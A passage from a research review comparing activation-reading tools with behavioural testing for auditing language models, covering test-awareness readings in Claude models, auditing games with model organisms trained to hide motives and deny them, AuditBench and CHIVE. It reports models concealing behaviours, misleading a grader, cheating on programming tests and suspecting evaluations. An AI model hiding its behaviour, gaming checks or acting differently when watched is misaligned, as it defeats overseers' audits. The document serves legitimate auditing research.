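| Details shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained reader identified a person's country correctly 72% of the time when the name was a clue and 3% when it wasn't. When the reader received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled details, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. It was apparently recovering the name and guessing the details from it. The 0.12 for Patchscopes comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and the method gets many tries.

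The researchers then trained the reader on a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible answers for each detail. The reader's average score was about 0.24 when the target had also been trained on these people and about 0.27 when it had not. Some of that is luck, since guessing among ten options should be right at least a tenth of the time. But the score should have been lower for the target that was not trained on these people if the answers had come from the target's activations.

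These results show the need for a test in which the reader and the target contain different information, so that the answer shows which model's information it used. Millicent Li and colleagues also suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently and checking whether the reader changes its response when it receives the target's activations.

Readers may still supply privileged information in some cases. The readers in this study had 8 billion parameters, and the trained one learned only from LatentQA's questions. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, which were trained on a wider mix of tasks, recovered some shuffled details they had never been given, though most of their answers were wrong. The activations may also hold less information than was assumed in the test, since a linear probe on them did only about as well as the reader on the made-up people.

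### Signs that a model suspects a test

The strongest case for privileged information concerns whether the model suspects a test, which readers often can't tell from a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grader model marked every description that referred to a test, and they flagged a transcript if it had at least one such description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for suspicion that the model had put into words.

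The transcripts came from seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of these 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed suspicion. One transcript included information that an engineer planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Opus did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

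The NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this rate as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just over 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use.

The comparison between tests and real use was one of three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In another, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted to know what it was. After the rewriting, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts on most evaluations and more on none, although several of the differences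 were within the noise.

Both manipulations change the text, so a judge given only the transcript might have shown the same pattern. Šekrst and Geld's objection about benchmark formats also applies to some of the descriptions that counted as signs of suspicion, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark. The grader was supposed to exclude descriptions of mere format, but these are hard to distinguish from signs of suspicion.

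In the remaining manipulation, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and steered the model's activations. They took the steering direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that announced a test and those on a matched prompt that didn't. Steering towards the announcement increased the signs of suspicion on all six evaluations tested, and steering away from it reduced them, even on exam questions where the model voiced no suspicion. The increase is weak evidence because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may just have described the addition. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that something along this direction was already present in the unsteered model and contributed to the descriptions.

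### A direction without a scale

The three manipulations show that the readings tend to rise and fall with things that should affect suspicion. They don't show that a reading of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time, or that it is 20% confident. The rule for flagging a transcript makes such an interpretation impossible. If a description at a random token mentions a test with probability p, and the researchers sample n tokens, then treating the tokens as independent gives:

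share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the same model with p at 1%, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10% of transcripts, sampling 50 would flag 39%, and sampling 200 would flag 87%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. This was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling is part of the reason for the shortfall. If the voiced suspicion takes up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But more sampling would not fully solve the problem, because even the descriptions at neighbouring tokens missed the suspicion.

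It would take less compute to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. When asked, the model could use the whole transcript to infer something it hadn't inferred when it wrote its response, or it could lie. They speculate that an NLA is less able to draw new inferences because it sees only one activation, and that it might be honest even if the target model isn't. They acknowledge that a probe might share these advantages. They didn't compare the NLA with a follow-up question, a probe or a judge that sees only the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show how much the NLA adds to any of them.

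### Readings in system cards

Anthropic now reports on models' unspoken suspicion that they are being tested in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In the Opus 4.6 card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes the model's lower rate of spoken suspicion as a "confounded" improvement, because other analysis suggested that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. In the June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that spoken suspicion was significantly higher than in earlier models.

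The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), goes further and reports a score based on the model's internals. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak, or the model's suspicion that it is being tested is not connected to anything it does. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

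This threshold is stricter than the rule in the NLA experiment, where a single mention of a test was enough, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. A high score is also stronger evidence, since it implies that suspicion influenced what the model did. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how much to discount the audit's other results. The wording also leaves it unclear how common suspicion was. The investigator sees both the transcript and the readings of the model's internals, so we can't tell from the score how much the readings add. A second judge could score the transcript alone for comparison.

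The same difficulty arises in one case from the audit of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and defined a variable declaring that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone who read the script would have seen that the declaration was false. The descriptions add the claim that the model had a grader in mind, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not independently check in this case.

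### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

Another test for privileged information is to train two models on the same facts about one of them. If that model then predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, it may be using information that the training examples don't contain.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an early experiment of this kind. The researchers asked models to predict their own responses to prompts they had not yet answered. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". After training on 30,000 such questions about itself, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same questions about Llama, was right 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted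 its own responses better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%), so general ability can't explain the models' advantage in predicting themselves.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its response internally and then extracts the requested property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama's advantage in predicting its own behavior also disappeared on a more practical question, whether it would change its answer when the user pushed back. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Later research on single decisions found that self-trained and cross-trained models predict equally well.

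Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the comparison from outputs to internals. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers, and trained models on three tasks:

- **Describing features.** The model receives the direction of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature and describes what activates it.
- **Predicting a replacement.** The target model processes "Paris is the capital of", but with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
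- **Predicting a deletion.** The target model answers a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A". The trained model predicts what the answer would be without that line.

The target for the replacement and deletion tasks was Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the replacement exactly in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B. On deletions, the figures were 83% and 58%. Without this training, Qwen scored 5% on replacements and 9% on deletions. It predicted that deleting the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers did change.

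For feature descriptions, Belinda Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the target and compared more outside models. The middle column of the table shows how closely the descriptions matched reference labels, as scored by a judge model. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the models had not trained on, predicted where the described direction was active. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

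| Trained model | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared map | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No model, label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The 70B model's activations have more dimensions than the target's, so it needs a map to convert between the two. Training this map in advance to match the two models' activations nearly tripled the score on whole activations. Without this advance training, the 70B model did worst, although it was the largest in the comparison.

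Belinda Li and colleagues see these results as evidence of privileged access, but the results from closely related models weaken that interpretation. Llama 3 8B is a different model from the target, Llama 3.1 8B, yet it described the target's features just as well. The researchers found that the similarity between the two models' activations predicts performance, so this similarity seems to be what matters. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues on these grounds that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with activations in its own format, whereas a dissimilar model has to learn to translate them. This is a good reason to build a reader from a copy of the target, but the advantage doesn't require the model to have special knowledge of itself.

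This argument doesn't explain the deletion task, where the trained model receives only text and has no activations to translate. A simpler explanation there is that a copy of Qwen tends to give Qwen's answers. It can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, while Llama would often choose differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences between two models can give a model an advantage in predicting itself without any introspection. A comparison with a close relative of Qwen would help test this explanation, as a similar comparison did for Llama's features. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) measures how well models predict themselves and leaves open where the information comes from.

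The advantage is useful whatever its source. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing SAE features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. A developer could describe a new model's features by training a copy of the model on a small number of labels and having it write the rest. But Belinda Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

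### Explanations that follow a changing model

A model that has learned to explain itself could still be reciting facts about an older version. Training changes a model's behaviour, while the explanations it trains on describe how it behaved before. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which version the explanations fit. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how deleting one element of a prompt would change its response, and added a penalty to keep its behaviour close to the original:

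loss = error in the explanations + λ × (change in behaviour from the original model)

The behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, and 63% for predicting whether a claimed role, such as teacher or novelist, would affect a refusal. Yet every explanation in the training data described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the original model better.

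The explanations also covered behaviour that the model learned separately. Guo, Ruis and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without giving it any explanations for them. It then correctly predicted the effect of deleting a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. A version that had learned to explain itself but had never trained on the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance level, so the explanations must have depended on what the model had just learned.

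One likely reason is that the model uses the same internal steps to give an answer and to explain it. When the researchers replaced activations at different layers and positions, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

It is less clear when explanations follow the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they did so only if at least 70% of the training labels agreed with that behaviour. In another, all the labels came from Llama, which agreed with the original Qwen on just 53% of examples. The explanations still fitted Qwen's current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The difference might be because the wrong labels in the first experiment were random, while Llama's presumably follow a pattern. Tests with different learning rates also gave evidence that agreement is not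 the only factor.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues propose using such explanations to monitor how further training changes a model, because nobody would have to write new labels after each change. But each of their models learned to explain only one kind of cue. In all of these tasks, an investigator could also find the answer by changing the cue and running the model again.

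## Which finds hidden behaviours better, reading activations or testing behaviour?

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it. Some investigators can only talk to the model, while others also get tools that read its activations. The researchers know what the behaviour is, so they can count how often investigators find it with each set of tools. Nobody can do that for a suspicion or an intention that a model picked up on its own.

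Researchers call a model prepared in this way a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. They usually train it to deny the behaviour, because a model that disclosed it when asked would be a poor stand-in for one with a hidden behaviour. The first investigators were people, but a person who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Most recent games therefore use an AI agent, which can be restarted with no memory of the answer as often as the researchers like.

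### Automated behavioural auditors

An investigator without access to activations can talk to the model, change its system prompt, or have it continue a partly written text. The continuation sometimes includes information the model would otherwise deny, probably because its training in secrecy mostly affects its replies as an assistant.

Much of this work is now automatic. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests a model through many long conversations. The user supplies a seed, a short instruction about what to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, plays the target model's user, simulates any tools the target calls, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds, and the UK AI Security Institute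 helps develop it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, so that models are less likely to identify them as tests.

Audits can work well on a model that isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Concealment makes auditing harder. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

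### A model with a hidden motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games, using a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during part of training. Three of four teams of people discovered this objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a version of the same model based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

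To create the motive, researchers invented an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The model first learned about the paper from made-up documents in its training text. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. The investigator has to find the single motive that leads the model to put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and break coding conventions.

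The investigator in the NLA game was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could always converse with the model. Depending on the run, it could also search the training data, use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or use an NLA. To win, its report had to establish that the model had learned that its odd behaviours were documented flaws in reward models, not just list those behaviours.

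Anthropic reports that agents without the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

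The SAE did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none that pointed to the motive behind them. In an earlier version of the game, by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE only if it had been trained on the same documents as the model. Such an SAE may mainly help agents search the training data for incriminating text. In the NLA game, both the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text that did not include the documents about the invented paper.

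An NLA raised agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, but gave no benefit when they could search only the text from the first stage of training. With only that text, agents often found the invented paper almost at once. They did better with less data because agents with all of it mostly searched the later stages, where they expected a fault to originate.

The NLA's success also depended on the layer it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide the choice of layer.

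It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it might have found only the concept of chocolate in an activation and supplied the invented paper from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLA training drew out knowledge already in the model. This may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the target model. But if the verbalizer did work this way, a behavioural method that gets the target model to write freely about itself might draw out the same knowledge with far less compute.

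The scoring is a smaller reason for caution. Another Claude model graded the reports, and the researchers added a rule to its instructions to credit evidence from the model's internals. They did this after finding that the older instructions undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new ones against 22 reports that two of them graded by hand. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but it helped them connect those habits to a motive.

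### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task, in which the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. They trained three kinds of model:

- One plays the guessing game, giving hints about a word it never says.
- One receives an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, and follows it without revealing it.
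- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. When the prompts demanded the secret outright, the best behavioural methods had the model being tested continue a partly written text. With these methods, the auditor found the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but did poorly on the secret word. The logit lens and SAEs usually improved on reading the conversation alone, but by less than these methods did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, in which case the activations contain little to find.

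Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on the same models. On the secret word, the oracle scored 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and did at least as well as the best behavioural method. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method and over 90% for the behavioural method. On the user's gender, the oracle at least matched the behavioural method, which again scored over 90%.

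So the oracle was most useful where it was hardest to get the model to reveal what it was hiding. Its lead on the secret word may be smaller than it looks, because Cywiński and colleagues found that their behavioural method did notably better on that task when combined with other techniques. But the oracle is simpler to use. It needed one question per task, while the earlier methods took up to four steps, which researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

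Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on six models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt. An agent that read the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. An earlier method of reading activation differences did equally well, and agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse. Comparing activations in this way requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

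### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that succeeds on one model may have been lucky, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to teach the model not to confess:

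14 behaviours × 2 ways of training them × 2 methods against confession = 56 models

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
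| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that has already begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs the target model on all of them and returns the results. Without it, the same three behavioural tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than conversation alone. Petri scored low partly because many of its standard seeds involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviours are of that kind.

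On average, the five internal tools helped only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

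Internal tools did comparatively well at revealing models' scepticism of AI regulation. On one model, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAE features, because those related to AI governance led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two behavioural tools that had a helper. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover models' habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. But when the model wrote the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

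Behavioural tools therefore perform better, but some of their lead may come from better prompts. The helpers wrote a wide range of prompts, and the agent could give them hints about what to try. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle always read activations from the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of Russian policy, those activations may contain no sign of it. Giving an oracle the activations from the helpers' prompts would show how much the prompts matter.

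Neither approach did well on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. These may be the models most like one that is good at hiding its behaviour, so the high scores on the easier models are not very reassuring.

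### Useful evidence that the agent doesn't use

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked each one separately by having a judge decide whether its output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given, or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the tool for continuing raw text, the agent never called it. When the agent could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper solves much of this problem for behavioural tools because it does the work automatically.

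A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Agents given Petri's transcripts found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when agents could only talk to the model. But they found concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

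Even when the agent sees good evidence, it may not reach the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. An SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. This also happened with behavioural evidence: Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

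These failures depend as much on the agent as on the tools. A more capable agent might get more from an SAE or an oracle, which could change how the tools rank. For now, an activation reader's accuracy on test questions is a poor predictor of whether it will help an audit.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A more basic problem is that a behaviour trained in for a game may be unusually easy to find in the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 game models, including some that had learned false facts and some that played the guessing game. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions, they calculated:

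trace = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model)

They then inserted the trace into another prompt to see which words it made likely, and also used it to steer the models. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the web texts weren't about food. When they steered a model that expressed a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included an offer of a cosy cat coffee.

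An agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations managed 39%. An agent that saw the results but could not prompt the models still managed 82%.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples slightly better by always favouring cakes, and nothing in the training discourages this. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the activation along the trace with the original model's value. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A behaviour that arises by accident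 in such training could therefore be much harder to read from activations than one that researchers put in for a game.

This may help explain why the internal tools in AuditBench worked best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour. But behavioural tools also worked best on those models, so narrow training can make the test too easy for both kinds of tool. Having the models continue raw text, with a helper, revealed the behaviour in over 80% of runs, since they can easily write another document like the ones they were trained on.

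### Mixing in ordinary data

The usual remedy is to add unrelated text to the fine-tuning data. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding even one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the model may then learn the intended behaviour less well, as happened most clearly with the smallest Llama model.

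Several of the game models were already trained on such data. Cywiński and colleagues trained their guessing-game and gender models on ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related text. For an earlier draft, they had trained without the ordinary chat, and they acknowledge that this made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues cite the added chat data to defend their own results, and their bad-advice models were trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. The oracle's 21% on the secret word is therefore not due only to the crudest kind of trace. However, added data addresses only the traces that researchers know about.

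Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the training method affects detection when the behaviour stays the same. They gave two models, each with about a billion parameters, one of three habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit in up to seven ways, adjusting the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

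Success at detecting the habits varied greatly between models that behaved alike. No ordinary training method, with or without unrelated data, made the habits consistently easier or harder to detect. Detection was often harder with a more realistic method, which worked the habit into the data from a late stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. It was usually much harder still in models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's output. An oracle's score on a single game model therefore depends partly on luck, and may be higher than an auditor should expect with a real model.

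These tests used prompts unrelated to the habits, and an investigator who read the models' ordinary output for such prompts also found almost nothing. So the results show that reading activations can be harder than it seemed in the early games, but not that behavioural testing would have done better.

The distortion can also work against internal methods. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, and that the logit lens then works less well. They retrained 80 models that followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original versions had learned to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most after retraining. Among 19 of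 the models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because in some of these models it was associated with worse conversation and less natural reasoning. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers and then to move the model's weights part of the way back to the original:

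final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

When q is 1, the model keeps the full behaviour and all the damage, and when q is 0, it is the original model. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour while restoring much of the model's general ability. But lowering q only shrinks the change that fine-tuning made to the weights and leaves its direction the same, so a weaker trace of the narrow training could survive.

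## Which explains a single decision better, reading activations or testing behaviour?

Outside auditing games, developers may want to know why a model did something odd in one conversation. Nobody planted the cause, so they can't check an explanation against a known answer, but they can still test the explanation's predictions.

### Explanations as predictions

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, its explanation was misleading, even though its answer about eagles was right.

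Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on this idea. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability to the extent that it lets an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. The main measure is:

precision = (changed inputs where the observer's prediction is right) / (changed inputs for which the explanation implies a prediction)

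GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was were almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.01 to 0.02).

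An observer can also predict many answers from common sense, without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without it:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The gain was between 11% and 37% for 18 models explaining their own decisions, which were mostly about short structured descriptions of subjects such as patients and employees. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it did take an active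 measure and steered the car into the men.

Asking a model which change would alter its decision doesn't work well either, so the reliable way to learn a change's effect is to run the model on the edited input. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the smallest edit that would reverse their own prediction about, for example, a person's income. On the income task, only 36% of the proposed edits reversed the prediction. When the edit didn't have to be small, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary.

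### From an odd response to a tested cause

CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026, runs such edits automatically, starting from real conversations instead of planted hints. One case involves a short JavaScript function, randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by a parameter named max, rounds down, and adds a parameter named min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

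CHIVE works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question for measuring it, such as whether a response gives the wrong upper limit.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and repeats this for 10 to 15 different edits. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
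4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported investigations go into the dataset.

The table shows what the agent found about Gemma's error.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
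| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The first and last rows correspond to 26 and 1 of 30 responses. Gemma apparently treats anything called max as the upper limit, mainly when there is also a parameter called min. The remaining edits test other explanations. The error is just as common without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script can't be the cause. Gemma also often makes the same error when asked to find a bug, so the error isn't merely due to a tendency to avoid pointing out bugs.

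An investigation of this quality costs about $1.90 in Opus fees: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. A cheaper version, with fewer experiments and 10 responses for each, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the target model.

The agent's written explanation may still be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits to test other methods.

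### A test for tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim, for example that renaming max and min to a and b would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, which is sensible because chance alone can shift the difference between two batches of 30 responses by up to about 25 points. The false claims sound plausible because they come from edits that the agent had considered worth trying.

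For Gemma, the pipeline produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed those with a vague mechanism, those whose result did not recur when another agent made the edit, and those whose edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294.

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it had only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with labelled features. It could choose which parts of the transcript to examine and what to ask the oracle.

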